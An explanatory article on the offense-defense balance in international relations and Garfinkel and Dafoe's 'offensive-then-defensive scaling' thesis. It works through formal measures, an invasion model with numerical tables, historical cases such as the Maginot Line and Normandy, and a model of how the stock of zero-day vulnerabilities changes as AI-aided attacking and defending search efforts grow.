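# How the offense-defense balance changes as investment in AI-enabled attack and defense grows

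## What the offense-defense balance is

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Scholars of international relations developed the idea to explain why states arm against each other and go to war, and they first applied it to the conquest of territory. Analysts now also apply it to cyberattacks, missiles and drones. The balance depends on the objective, the form of conflict and the actors involved, so the same two countries can face one balance on land and another in their computer networks.

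In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how the balance changes when attacker and defender both invest more, whereas most writers have treated it as a fixed property of an era and its weapons. They concluded that growth on both sides tends to help the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high, a pattern they named offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling. They were then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and were thinking of AI, because software that finds security flaws or steers drones can multiply what each side brings to a conflict.

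### From the security dilemma to a ratio

Much of the modern debate goes back to *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978). The security dilemma is that many steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy also threatened every country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade. Jervis argued that how severe the dilemma is depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and on whether attack or defense has the advantage. In his usage, offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own.

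Jervis then separated two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on offensive forces. The second is whether a state is better off striking first with the forces it already has.

The money question matters mostly for arms races. Suppose 50 cents of defense cancels a dollar of offense. If a state's neighbor adds $10 million in offense, the state can restore its security with $5 million. The neighbor needs still less to respond, and the race dies down. If canceling a dollar takes more than a dollar, each response is larger than the last. The timing question matters for crises, since a state that expects to gain by striking first has reason not to wait. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later proposed treating first-strike advantage as a separate concept, and Garfinkel and Dafoe agreed, which leaves the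 money question as the core of the balance.

Later authors tried to make that question measurable. Sean Lynn-Jones (1995) discussed the investment ratio that the attacking state needs for victory. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compared the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's deployed forces. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, accepted as a measure either the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest or the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources.

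Lynn-Jones counted only technology as part of the balance, while Van Evera added military doctrine, geography, the social structure of states and their alliances. Van Evera also pointed out that conquest is almost never easier than defense, so "offense dominant" usually means only that attack is easier than normal.

### From conquest to cyberattack

Only the wording of these definitions ties them to territory, and writers on computer security began to borrow them around 2010. A cyberattack is an attempt to exploit someone else's computer systems to steal information, interrupt a service or damage machinery that the computers control. Many attacks start from a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code or technique that uses the flaw. When the software's makers learn of a vulnerability, they can write a patch, a change to the software that removes it,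 but a patch protects only those who install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that an attacker knows about and the makers do not, so no patch exists yet. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, used four zero-days in the Windows operating system.

Many policymakers and analysts assumed that cyberspace favors the attacker. Slayton (2017) disputed this in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, using Stuxnet as a test case. Slayton argued that a measurement of the balance must include an operation's value to each side as well as its cost, that the balance depends heavily on the skill of the organizations involved, and that attackers lose much of their advantage when they target physical infrastructure instead of information networks. Harvard's Belfer Center, which published a summary of the work, says the belief in offensive dominance is not based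 on a clear conception or measurement of the balance. Slayton's accompanying policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), adds that both attack and defense get easier as an organization becomes better at managing complex technology, which would mean that two defenders running identical software can face quite different balances.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars seem to lean toward the view that offense has the advantage, but have not reached a consensus. The paper examines only which way AI may push the balance, not where it stands now. The direction of change is easier to study than the current level, and Garfinkel and Dafoe posed a similar kind of question in 2019. The think-tank analyst Withers also examined how emerging AI capabilities relate to the cyber balance in *Tipping the Scales* (2025).

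### What a fixed ratio hides

Lynn-Jones illustrated the 1995 definition with numbers. If a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that invests $1 million in defense, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe noticed that this example assumes the same ratio holds at every scale, which is not guaranteed. For one ratio to describe the balance, $6 million must be just enough to overcome $2 million, $60 million just enough to overcome $20 million, and so on.

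Their counterexample is a wall that costs $1 million to build along half of a country's border and $2 million along all of it. If only half is built, an attacker can march through the open half, so the first million buys the defender very little protection. Once the wall is finished, the attacker has to break through it. The second million therefore adds far more protection than the first, and an attacker who has also doubled its budget may still be worse off than before, even though the ratio of spending between the two sides hasn't changed.

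France's defenses in 1940 are a historical example. The Maginot Line, a string of fortifications, covered part of France's eastern border but not the border between France and Belgium or the one between Belgium and Germany. Germany's invasion plan depended on that gap. Historical accounts suggest that cost was a significant reason France left it, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources. This is a guess, and it depends on how France would have spent the extra money, since more guns on the existing line would not have closed the gap.

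Earlier work came close to recognizing that the balance can vary with the size of the forces. Glaser and Kaufmann tied their ratio to the forces the defender has deployed, which allows the ratio to change with the size of the deployment, but they did not explore this. In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, Lynn-Jones (2001) imagined measuring the balance through a yearly exercise at the US Army's training center at Fort Irwin, California. The defending commander would get a fixed budget, and the attacker's budget would rise until the attackers won at a set rate. In a footnote, Lynn-Jones suggests running the exercise with brigades and again with divisions to see whether the balance changes. He then mentions that one could average the results, which would hide the variation that Garfinkel and Dafoe set out to explain.

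They replaced the single ratio with measures that depend on how much the defender invests, and they allowed for partial and uncertain success, where older definitions had assumed either victory or defeat. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), a shorter article from December of that year, explains the main claim using the example of two neighboring armies that both double in size. Research on combat suggests that the effect depends on how large the armies already are. When they are small, the border has many thinly held stretches, and doubling mainly lets the attacker send more soldiers through them. As the armies keep growing, the defender fills those stretches until few weak points remain, and further growth then helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected growing investment in the search for software flaws to help attackers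 first and defenders later in a similar way. They offered OD-scaling as a useful baseline assumption for a range of conflicts, not as a law.

### Three ways technology shifts the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguished three routes by which new technology can change the relative ease of attack and defense.

1. **A new form of conflict.** Cyberattack brought its own balance with it. Before computer networks there was none to discuss.
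2. **A changed contest.** The form of conflict stays the same, but the same forces now produce a different result. By the usual account, an army attacking an equal opponent would have done better with the weapons of the mid-nineteenth century than with those of the early twentieth, when defenders had machine guns and barbed wire.
3. **More investment.** The contest works as it did before, and both sides bring more to it, because they have grown richer or because technology has made their tools cheaper or more powerful.

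"Investment" in the last of these covers capability as well as money. If a new tool lets the same team find twice as many software flaws on the same budget, the team's investment has doubled in the model. Progress in AI can therefore be treated as a rise in investment, even though the argument was originally about the size of armies.

Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it understandable that scholars had paid little attention to growing investment, because most of the literature concerned ground invasions and counted soldiers, whose numbers technology does not increase very directly. An extra copy of a program, by contrast, costs little to run, and that cost tends to fall as computing gets cheaper. Some robots may scale in the same way. The military analyst Paul Scharre has suggested that falling manufacturing costs could allow swarms of billions of drones. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected growing investment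 to become much harder to ignore as conflict became more automated, and their main examples were flaw-finding tools and drone swarms.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also concentrated on growing investment because its effects may be easier to forecast than those of new kinds of weapon. In the December article, they borrowed the political scientist Samuel Huntington's distinction between qualitative and quantitative change. The arrival of the dreadnought, a new type of battleship, was a qualitative change, while the race between Britain and Germany to build more of them was a quantitative one. New kinds of weapon call for new tactics, which armies work out partly by trial and error, so their effects are hard to foresee. In the years before 1914, for example, most analysts failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had already tilted the balance toward defense. The effects of having more of something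 familiar may follow regular patterns.

That is a good reason to study quantitative change first. It does not show that AI will affect war mostly through quantitative change, and the authors did not claim it does. They also expected AI to cause a great many qualitative changes in war, and allowed that an unforeseen one might have the greatest impact.

### Why the balance matters, and who doubts it

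The traditional view holds that easy conquest makes war more likely. Van Evera listed ten reasons, among them that aggression becomes more tempting, that states seize territory to protect what they have, and that they race harder for arms. Another is that each side has a stronger motive to strike first. Suppose a surprise attack turns a 2:1 disadvantage in forces into a 2:1 advantage. If conquest requires a 3:1 advantage, the attacker gains little from the surprise. If it requires only 1.5:1, the attacker wins the war.

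Merely believing that offense has the advantage can cause much of this damage. Jervis described how Bismarck's short, decisive wars led the European powers before 1914 to expect the next war to be quick, so they kept large arms budgets and felt pressure to strike early. The war instead became a long stalemate in the trenches. Van Evera concluded that states imagine offense dominance more often than they face it.

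James Fearon, a political scientist, argued instead that states should be more careful about starting a war when conquest is easy, because they face a greater risk of total defeat. Van Evera thought the logic was sound but knew of very few policymakers who had ever reasoned that way.

Other critics doubt that anyone can measure the balance. *Correspondence* (Glaser, Goddard and colleagues, 1999) is an exchange of letters on the matter between three critics and Van Evera, Glaser and Kaufmann. Critics often call Van Evera's broad definition circular. If the balance means the feasibility of conquest, including everything that affects it, then the theory comes close to saying that war is likely when war is likely to succeed. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, reviewed similar objections to the investment ratio, which some scholars would replace with more concrete quantities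 such as the attacker's casualties per unit of territory taken. Blagden kept the concept but gave it a smaller role. In this account, rivalry between states has political causes, and the balance affects whether a state with a motive to attack thinks that attacking is worthwhile.

Lynn-Jones gave a fair answer to the problem of measuring the balance by comparing it to inflation. No one observes inflation directly, and the choice of goods in a price index is somewhat arbitrary, yet the index still shows trends. A trend is enough for OD-scaling, provided that the balance is measured the same way as investment grows.

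Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, questioned whether more offensive advantage is always worse. In their model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. If each state has resources of 1, spends a share *a* on arms and splits a disputed prize worth *v* equally with the other, peace is worth 1 − *a* + *v*/2 to each state per period. When defense is very strong, a small *a* deters attack and both states do well. As offense gets stronger, deterrence requires more arms and peace is worth less. When offense is very strong, war is likely but short, and states spend less on preparing for it because being the attacker matters more than having a somewhat larger army. Welfare is therefore U-shaped and lowest at intermediate offensive advantage, where arms are costly and wars are long.

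Their examples include Japan, where warlords fought for more than a century until better military organization and new weapons allowed three successive leaders to unify the country, and China, which the state of Qin conquered in nine years. The authors still urged caution. States are best off when defense is strong, and leaders have often expected quick victories but ended up in wars of attrition, as Germany did in the Soviet Union after 1941.

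The upturn at the offensive end also depends on the winner absorbing the loser, which ends spending on their rivalry. A gang that breaks into a hospital's network doesn't end a rivalry, so the argument is little reassurance about such cyberattacks. Bressler and colleagues also define the balance as everything other than arms levels that helps one side or the other, so states in their model can arm as heavily as they like without changing it. Dafoe, who co-wrote their paper, had rejected that assumption in a 2019 paper with Garfinkel.

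## The measures of the balance and the invasion model

Garfinkel and Dafoe took their starting point from economics, where a contest success function relates what two rivals put into a conflict to how it turns out. Let *A* be the attacker's investment, *D* the defender's, and *S* some measure of how well the attack goes. Then

expected value of *S* = *F*(*A*, *D*)

Garfinkel and Dafoe let *S* be whatever measure suits the attack, such as the area of land captured, the economic value of that land, or simply whether the attack succeeds. Economists usually use only the last of these, so that *S* has two values, win or lose.

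### Two measures of the balance

The function *F* describes the whole contest. To get from it to a statement about the balance, one has to hold something fixed. Ratio-for-success holds the result fixed. Choose a level of success *s* and find the smallest attacking investment that reaches it:

ratio-for-success(*D*) = *D* ÷ (smallest *A* for which *F*(*A*, *D*) = *s*)

The defender's investment is the numerator so that a higher value means an easier attack. Lynn-Jones's 3:1 ratio therefore becomes one third. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio is the inverse of this measure when the attacker wants certain victory.

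Success-from-a-ratio holds the relative size of the two investments fixed. If the defender invests *r* times as much as the attacker, then

success-from-a-ratio(*D*) = *F*(*D*/*r*, *D*)

When *r* = 1, the two sides invest equally. This roughly matches Van Evera's test, in which an aggressor faces a state with comparable resources.

Both measures can change as *D* grows. A measure shows offensive scaling if it rises, defensive scaling if it falls, and OD-scaling if it rises when *D* is low enough and falls when *D* is high enough. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the two measures to change in similar ways in most cases, so analyzing one is often enough.

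The definition of OD-scaling is quite weak because it covers only the two ends of the curve. It doesn't specify the level of investment at which the curve turns, which is what anyone forecasting a real conflict would most want to know. A rising measure means that attack is easier than it was at a lower level of investment, but attack may still be harder than defense.

### What to count as investment

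Garfinkel and Dafoe allow *A* and *D* to be measured in three kinds of unit: resources such as dollars, capabilities such as quality-adjusted armored divisions, and the utility each side gives up by investing. Lost utility is often closest to what matters for strategy, but it is hard to measure. Dollars are easier to count, though connecting them to anything of strategic interest may take further assumptions.

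The choice between measuring investment in dollars and in capability can change the answer. If a tool doubles what both sides' staff can do on the same budget, investment has doubled in units of capability, but in dollars it hasn't scaled and only *F* has changed.

Uneven costs can reverse the direction of scaling. If each additional soldier costs the defender more than the last while the attacker's cost per soldier stays flat, the attacker's army grows faster when both budgets grow equally. The same contest can then show defensive scaling when investment is measured in soldiers and offensive scaling when it is measured in dollars.

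### Building the invasion model

The attacker in the model wants to get ground forces across a border. The defender uses a forward defense, keeping most of its troops near the border, so the attacker has to break through somewhere to advance. *S* is the size of the force that gets through. Garfinkel and Dafoe use it as a stand-in for what that force could do next, such as capturing territory or striking the remaining defenders from the side and rear.

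Three numbers describe the front:

- ***N*** is the number of points where the attacker might strike.
- ***B*** is the breakthrough ratio, the number of attackers needed at a point for each defender there. Troops who advance are more exposed than troops behind cover, so *B* is greater than 1. An old rule of thumb puts it at three.
- ***M*** is the largest force that can usefully fight at one point. Beyond it, troops endanger one another, block one another's movement and make a better target for artillery.

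The defender doesn't know where the attack will come. Any stretch held more thinly than the rest would invite attack, so the defender spreads its force evenly, with *D*/*N* at each point, up to the limit *M*.

The attacker does the opposite, filling one point up to *M* soldiers before sending any to a second. It loses *B* soldiers for every defender at a point, but any further soldiers it sends there get through without loss. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that these two plans form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own plan.

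What gets through at each point is the number of attackers there minus *B* times the number of defenders, or nothing if that is negative. Adding up all the points gives the contest success function:

expected value of *S* = sum over *i* = 1 to *N* of max(0, *Aᵢ* − *B* × *Dᵢ*)

where *Dᵢ* = min(*M*, *D*/*N*) and *Aᵢ* = max(0, min(*M*, *A* − *M* × (*i* − 1)))

The expression for *Aᵢ* just says that the attacker fills the points one after another until it runs out of soldiers.

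For simplicity, the invasion model assumes that the attacker must destroy every defender at a point to break through there, and that each side's losses are proportional to the size of the force it faces. It also assumes that all points on the front are alike and that no reinforcements arrive during the battle. The defender has no warning of where the attack will come, and both sides place their forces as well as they can given that.

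### A worked example

Garfinkel and Dafoe plotted the function for ten points and a breakthrough ratio of 2, in units that make *M* equal to 1. The arithmetic for armies of equal size is as follows.

| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Attackers lost per point attacked | Attackers through per point attacked | Points attacked | Total through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
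| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

At size 1, the attacker sends its whole army to one point, where it meets a tenth of the defender's army. It loses 0.2 clearing those defenders, and 0.8 gets through. At size 2, the attacker can fill two points. It loses twice as much at each, but 0.6 gets through at each, for a total of 1.2. At size 3, the gain from a third point exactly offsets the added losses at the other two, so the total stays at 1.2. At size 4, the added losses exceed the gain from a fourth point, and the total falls back to 0.8. At size 5, the defender has half a unit at every point. Clearing a point would then take a full unit, which is all the attacker can fit there, so nobody gets through.

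For armies of whole-number size *x*, the total is *x* − *x*²/5. The first term is the attacking army. The second is its losses, which grow with the square of *x* because the attacker strikes at more points and meets more defenders at each. (Between whole numbers the curve dips, because a half-filled point can use up all its soldiers on clearing the defenders. At size 2.5 only 1.0 gets through.)

In general, the attack fails completely once the defender's army reaches *M* × *N* ÷ *B*. Doubling the length of the front doubles this threshold. When *M* × *N* is 10, raising *B* from 2 to 3 lowers the threshold from 5 to about 3.3.

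Beyond that point, the size of the attacking army no longer matters, since no attacker can put more than *M* at one place. To get one unit through, the attacker needs 1.4 units against a defender of size 1, 1.8 against 2, 2.8 against 3 and 5 against 4. Ratio-for-success, the defender's size divided by the attacker's, therefore rises from 0.71 to 1.11, then falls to 1.07 and 0.80. Against a defender of size 5, no army is large enough. Both measures therefore show OD-scaling.

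The early rise, however, depends on measuring success by the number of soldiers who get through. As a share of the attacking army, the force that gets through falls from 80 percent at size 1 to 60, 40, 20 and then zero, so growth never helps the attacker on that measure. Counting soldiers makes sense if the attacker needs a fixed number of them across the border, for example to seize a particular city. It makes less sense if they have to defeat the remaining defenders, because the number of defenders also grows.

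### How much the simplifications matter

In an appendix, Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed the assumptions one at a time and found that reasonable changes, including adding reinforcements and using a more realistic rule for losses, did not change the basic mechanism.

Under Lanchester's square law, a well-known alternative to the model's rule for losses, a force's fighting strength grows with the square of its size. If this law replaces the model's rule while both sides' deployments and the 2:1 breakthrough ratio stay the same, the totals for armies of size 1 to 5 become 0.98, 1.83, 2.4, 2.4 and zero. The peak is higher and comes later, but the attack still fails at size 5.

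The breakthrough ratio, *B*, is a bigger worry. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, compared force ratios with relative losses in 628 battles and found little consistent relationship. The data didn't support the versions of the three-to-one rule that the institute tested, and gave little support to Lanchester's square law. Any value of *B* above 1 produces the rise and fall of OD-scaling, so *B* doesn't have to be three. But the turning point depends on *B*, and if the true ratio varies unpredictably from battle to battle, a defender that relies on the formula may have far less protection than it expects.

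### Older research on troops and space

Well before 1914, soldiers were asking how thinly an army could hold a line. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German General Staff until 1905, estimated that the French would have about four men per meter on a 500-kilometer line, few enough that a breakthrough might be possible. The French similarly calculated that a German army coming through Belgium would thin out to two men per meter. They concluded that they could cut such an army in half, so they discounted the danger.

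The British military writer Basil Liddell Hart gave the idea its modern form in a 1960 article, *The Ratio of Troops to Space*. A defender with enough troops to cover the whole front with interlocking fire could hold out against a much larger army, as the Germans did on the Western Front in 1915 with 6,000 men per mile against local odds of about five to one. With fewer troops than that minimum, even a modest attack could succeed. Liddell Hart also found that the number needed had fallen as weapons improved, from 20,000 men per mile in the Napoleonic Wars to under 1,000 in the Boer War.

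These figures are weak evidence because Liddell Hart included reserves in some and left them out of others. His theory had also failed once. In the late 1930s, he judged the Polish border too thinly held but thought the French frontier had enough troops to be safe from invasion. Germany then broke through in the Ardennes, which the Allies had left weakly defended. A high average density helps little if the troops are in the wrong place, and the invasion model excludes that mistake by assuming that the defender deploys optimally. Luvaas's *Liddell Hart and the Mearsheimer Critique* reviews a book in which the political scientist John Mearsheimer accuses Liddell Hart of later manipulating the record of these errors.

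Mearsheimer built on Liddell Hart's theory in the 1980s to ask whether NATO could stop a Soviet invasion of West Germany. Roads and terrain limit how many attackers can fight in one place, so an attacker with a large overall advantage can't use all of it at once. Mearsheimer assumed the three-to-one rule and at most one attacking brigade per seven kilometers, and suggested one defending brigade per 15 kilometers as a rule of thumb. Under Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, the same numbers mean that the attack fails at one defending brigade per 21 kilometers, so Mearsheimer's rule leaves some margin.

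By the end of the Cold War, many analysts believed that a defender needed a fixed minimum force, usually around one division for every 25 to 30 kilometers of front. At the RAND Corporation, a think tank, Davis, Howe and colleagues (1989) estimated in *Variables Affecting Central-Region Stability* that NATO needed 27 divisions on its central front. In their simulations, however, 18 divisions also held if they fell back to a river line or began moving their reserves before the attack, so the minimum varied greatly with the defender's plan.

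### The larger model of 1991

Biddle, Gray and colleagues (1991) pursued that point with a far more detailed model in *Defense at Low Force Levels*. They described an invasion as a race between the attacker and the defender's reserves. The attacker masses its forces at one place, which the defender doesn't know in advance, and the defender's forward troops there try to hold until reserves arrive. Terrain limits the size of the first assault wave, so if both armies shrink by half, the wave can stay the same size while the force it meets is halved.

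In the invasion model, success is the territory that the attacker takes and keeps. With equal armies on an 850-kilometer front, the attacker's gain rises from zero as both armies grow, peaks somewhere around 10,000 to 15,000 armored vehicles or their equivalent, and then falls as they grow to about 50,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite this as an example of OD-scaling, in which growth on both sides favors offense at first and then defense.

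The two models give different reasons why small armies achieve little. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, few soldiers get through. In the 1991 model, an attacker with a small army may get through but doesn't have the troops to hold what it has taken against counterattacks. The historian Archer Jones reached a similar view in 1987 from a survey of Western warfare. He found that attackers did best when the number of troops on both sides was neither very low nor very high for the space. When both sides had few troops, as in much of the Thirty Years' War, armies could roam and plunder but could not hold a country. The front hardly moved when both had many, as in the First World War.

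The outcome of the 1991 model also depends heavily on the defender's tactics. Biddle and colleagues let the defender adapt, so as its army shrinks it deploys in greater depth, holds back more reserves and uses more of them to counterattack. The attacker's gains then grow only modestly as forces shrink, and there is no threshold at which the defense collapses. When they fixed the defender's depth at roughly what suits an army of 45,000 vehicles, the attacker broke through at almost every force level below about 40,000. The defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model has no reserves, which is close to the best plan for a large army but a poor one for a small army. Their model therefore probably exaggerates how well attackers do at low force levels.

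France in 1940 illustrates the danger of having no reserve. Posen, a political scientist, recounts that when Winston Churchill asked the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, where his "mass of manoeuvre", or reserve, was, Gamelin replied that there was none. The French had planned for one but had already sent it to the Netherlands, and the center was brittle when the Germans crossed the river Meuse. The gap beside the Maginot Line was therefore only part of France's weakness.

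The two models differ again at high force levels. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, once every point has enough defenders, no attackers get through, however large their army. In the 1991 model, surplus troops wait behind the first wave, replace its losses and guard its flanks, so extra troops still help the attacker. An attacker with a 2:1 advantage over 50,000 defending vehicles gains about 100 kilometers. If both sides cut their forces to 25,000 vehicles each, the attacker gains less than 50 kilometers. The defender loses less ground even though lower force levels, taken alone, favor the attacker. A more even ratio can easily help a defender more than larger armies on both sides would.

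None of this work tests the models against real wars. Biddle and colleagues checked their hypotheses with JANUS, a detailed combat simulation from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, so the agreement is between two models. The case for OD-scaling in ground war rests on a plausible mechanism that appears in models of very different complexity, and on Jones's reading of history.

### The Normandy landings

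Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the model with the Allied invasion of France in June 1944, where most of its parts are easy to find. The Allies ran a long disinformation campaign that left the Germans unsure where the landing would come, so the Germans had to spread their forces over many plausible sites. The Allies could then heavily outnumber them at the places they chose. Attacking from the sea was still so hard that the Allies suffered several times as many casualties as the defenders. They also seem to have come close to the limit on how many troops they could usefully concentrate in one place, since Sword Beach was congested even though they landed on five beaches and in several waves.

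Garfinkel and Dafoe then imagine the same invasion at other scales. With far larger forces on both sides, the Germans could more easily have defended every landing site they thought plausible. With far smaller forces, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve their aims on the mainland. An attack at an intermediate scale would have had the best chance of success.

This example illustrates the mechanism well but is not evidence for the curve. The landings happened once, at one pair of force levels, so they give only one point. The other two points come from the same reasoning that went into the model, so they cannot confirm it. The large-scale version also assumes that German commanders would have spread the extra divisions along the coast. A successful deception could have drawn many of those divisions to the wrong place, as France's reserve had gone to the Netherlands four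 years earlier.

A real test would compare many attacks with similar weapons and force ratios but different numbers of troops per kilometer. Liddell Hart and Jones both compared wars from different centuries, which differed in weapons as well as troop density.

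## The model of the search for software flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe built a second model to ask how an attacker's supply of zero-days changes as both sides search harder for software flaws. It is almost the same as the invasion model, with flaws in a program in place of points on a front and search effort in place of soldiers. The attacker is any party that wants zero-days for a particular system, and the defender is everyone with an interest in patching that system, taken together.

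### From effort to zero-days

Let *N* be the number of flaws in the system, *A* the attacker's effort and *D* the defender's, in units such that one unit finds one flaw on average. The attacker finds *A* flaws, or all *N* if its effort is large enough, which is min(*N*, *A*). The defender likewise finds min(*N*, *D*) and misses the rest. If the two searches are independent, any flaw the attacker finds has the same chance as any other of being one the defender missed, namely (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) ÷ *N*. Multiplying the attacker's finds by that chance gives the contest success function:

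expected zero-days = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) ÷ *N*

Garfinkel and Dafoe declared three simplifying assumptions:

- **Independent finds.** Knowing which flaws one side has found says nothing about which ones the other has found.
- **No new flaws.** The system contains the same *N* flaws throughout the period.
- **Linear returns.** Each extra unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last, until none are left.

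The formula also assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations with weak security, restates the result more carefully: the attacker can use any flaw that the defender has not both identified and fixed. The formula counts every flaw the same, whether it crashes a program or gives the attacker control of the machine, and it treats the whole contest as a single round. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledged this last limit in a footnote, where they guessed that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern but said they hadn't explored the question in depth.

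The model also treats the defender as a single body, which leaves out a choice that governments face. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?*, by Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, models nations that must choose between sharing the flaws they discover, which protects their own networks, and exploiting them against others. A government agency that keeps a flaw secret adds to *A*, even if its official job is defense.

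### Ten flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe plotted the function for a system with ten flaws. When both sides put in the same effort *x*, up to ten, it reduces to *x* − *x*²/10. The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the second subtracts those the defender has also found.

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Expected overlap with the defender's finds | Expected zero-days |
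|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

At effort 1, the two sides will probably find different flaws, so the attacker keeps almost everything it finds. At effort 9, each side misses one flaw, and the attacker has a zero-day unless both miss the same one.

An extra unit of attacking effort adds (10 − *D*)/10 of a zero-day, and an extra unit of defending effort removes *A*/10. When both sides add the same small amount of effort, the attacker gains more than the defender as long as *A* + *D* is less than 10, the number of flaws. If both sides have made equal effort, the turning point comes when each has found half of the flaws.

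For armies of equal size and a breakthrough ratio of 2, the invasion model gave *x* − *x*²/5. Setting that ratio to 1 gives the software formula exactly. But the defending army spreads itself thinly over every point, while a bug-hunting team covers a few flaws completely and the rest not at all.

Ratio-for-success, the defender's effort divided by the effort an attacker needs to expect one zero-day, shows the same rise and fall. The attacker needs 1.1 units of effort against a defender who spends 1, 2 units against a defender who spends 5, and 10 units against a defender who spends 9. The ratio therefore rises from 0.9 to 2.5, then falls back to 0.9. Once the defender has spent more than 9, less than one flaw remains on average, so no attacker can expect to find a whole zero-day.

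### An attacker who searches harder

For success-from-a-ratio, Garfinkel and Dafoe showed only the case of equal effort. The results for other ratios, and the calculations that follow, apply the same formula but do not appear in their paper.

Suppose the attacker always puts in twice the defender's effort. When the defender has found five of the ten flaws, the attacker has found all ten and holds five zero-days, which is the peak. The attacker then has nothing left to find, so each further flaw the defender finds removes one zero-day, until none remain. An attacker with ten times the defender's effort peaks at nine zero-days, when the defender has found only one flaw. An attacker with half the defender's effort never expects to hold more than 1.25.

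All three end with nothing when the defender's effort reaches ten. More effort by the attacker raises the peak but can't create flaws. This is the model's most encouraging feature for a defender who expects rich opponents, but it depends heavily on the defender being able to find the last flaw.

### When one flaw is enough

The expected number of zero-days is a natural measure for someone who stockpiles them, but an attacker who wants to get into one network may need only one.

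If a system has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 990 of them, the defender has found 99 percent, but the attacker can still expect 990 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 9.9 zero-days. This is far below the peak of 250 but plenty for a break-in. The expected number doesn't fall below one until each side has found 999.

The attacker's chance of having at least one zero-day is even worse for the defender. If each side finds 999 of the 1,000 flaws, the attacker has a zero-day unless both missed the same flaw, so the chance is 99.9 percent, the same as if each side finds just one flaw. In between, the attacker is practically certain to have one. The curve still satisfies the definition of OD-scaling, since it rises at the start and falls at the end, but nearly all of the fall happens when the defender finds the last flaw.

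The defender does better on other measures. The share of the attacker's finds that are zero-days falls steadily from the first unit of defensive effort, just as the share of soldiers who got across the border fell in the invasion model. Some attacks also need several flaws in combination. Stuxnet, for example, exploited four. If an attack requires four at once, it becomes impossible in the ten-flaw system once the defender has found seven, because only three are left.

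The model predicts that more searching eventually helps defenders, but the share of flaws that must be found first depends on the attacker's goal. It could be half, but for a gang that needs only one way in, it is close to all of them.

### What happens when the assumptions give way

Garfinkel and Dafoe tested their assumptions in an appendix and reported that the basic mechanism still holds when attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, and when extra effort brings diminishing returns. They also reported that more overlap helps the defender. Two simple cases show how much overlap and diminishing returns can each matter.

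In the extreme case of correlation, both sides find flaws in exactly the same order, easiest first. An attacker who makes the same effort as the defender then never gets a zero-day at any level of investment, so the early rise disappears. An attacker who makes twice the effort still peaks at five zero-days out of ten flaws, the same as when finds are independent, because by then it has found every flaw. Correlation therefore protects a defender well against an attacker who makes equal effort, but much less well against one who searches harder.

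To model diminishing returns, suppose that each unit of effort finds one of the ten flaws at random, including flaws that the same side has already found. Early effort is then about as productive as before, but later effort mostly finds the same flaws again. When both sides make equal effort, the attacker expects 0.9 zero-days at effort 1 and 2.5 at effort 7. At effort 10, where the linear formula gives zero, the attacker still expects 2.3. This falls to 1.1 at effort 20 and 0.4 at effort 30, but never reaches zero. The expected number of zero-days still rises and then falls, as Garfinkel and Dafoe said, but the defender needs several times as much effort to get most of the benefit.

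Real searches do seem to slow down. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that both humans and computers discover flaws at a rate that starts high and then decreases. CSET models the initial rate and how quickly it falls. If a new technique only speeds up a search that would soon stop finding flaws, testers can find most or all of them, perhaps before the software is released. If the technique is more creative and keeps finding flaws that earlier methods would have missed, attackers can also keep finding flaws for longer, and CSET suggests that the technique may do more harm than good. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, faster search raises *A* and *D*, while more creative search also raises the *N* that anyone can reach. CSET described its models as highly uncertain and thought that their main benefit might be to make assumptions explicit.

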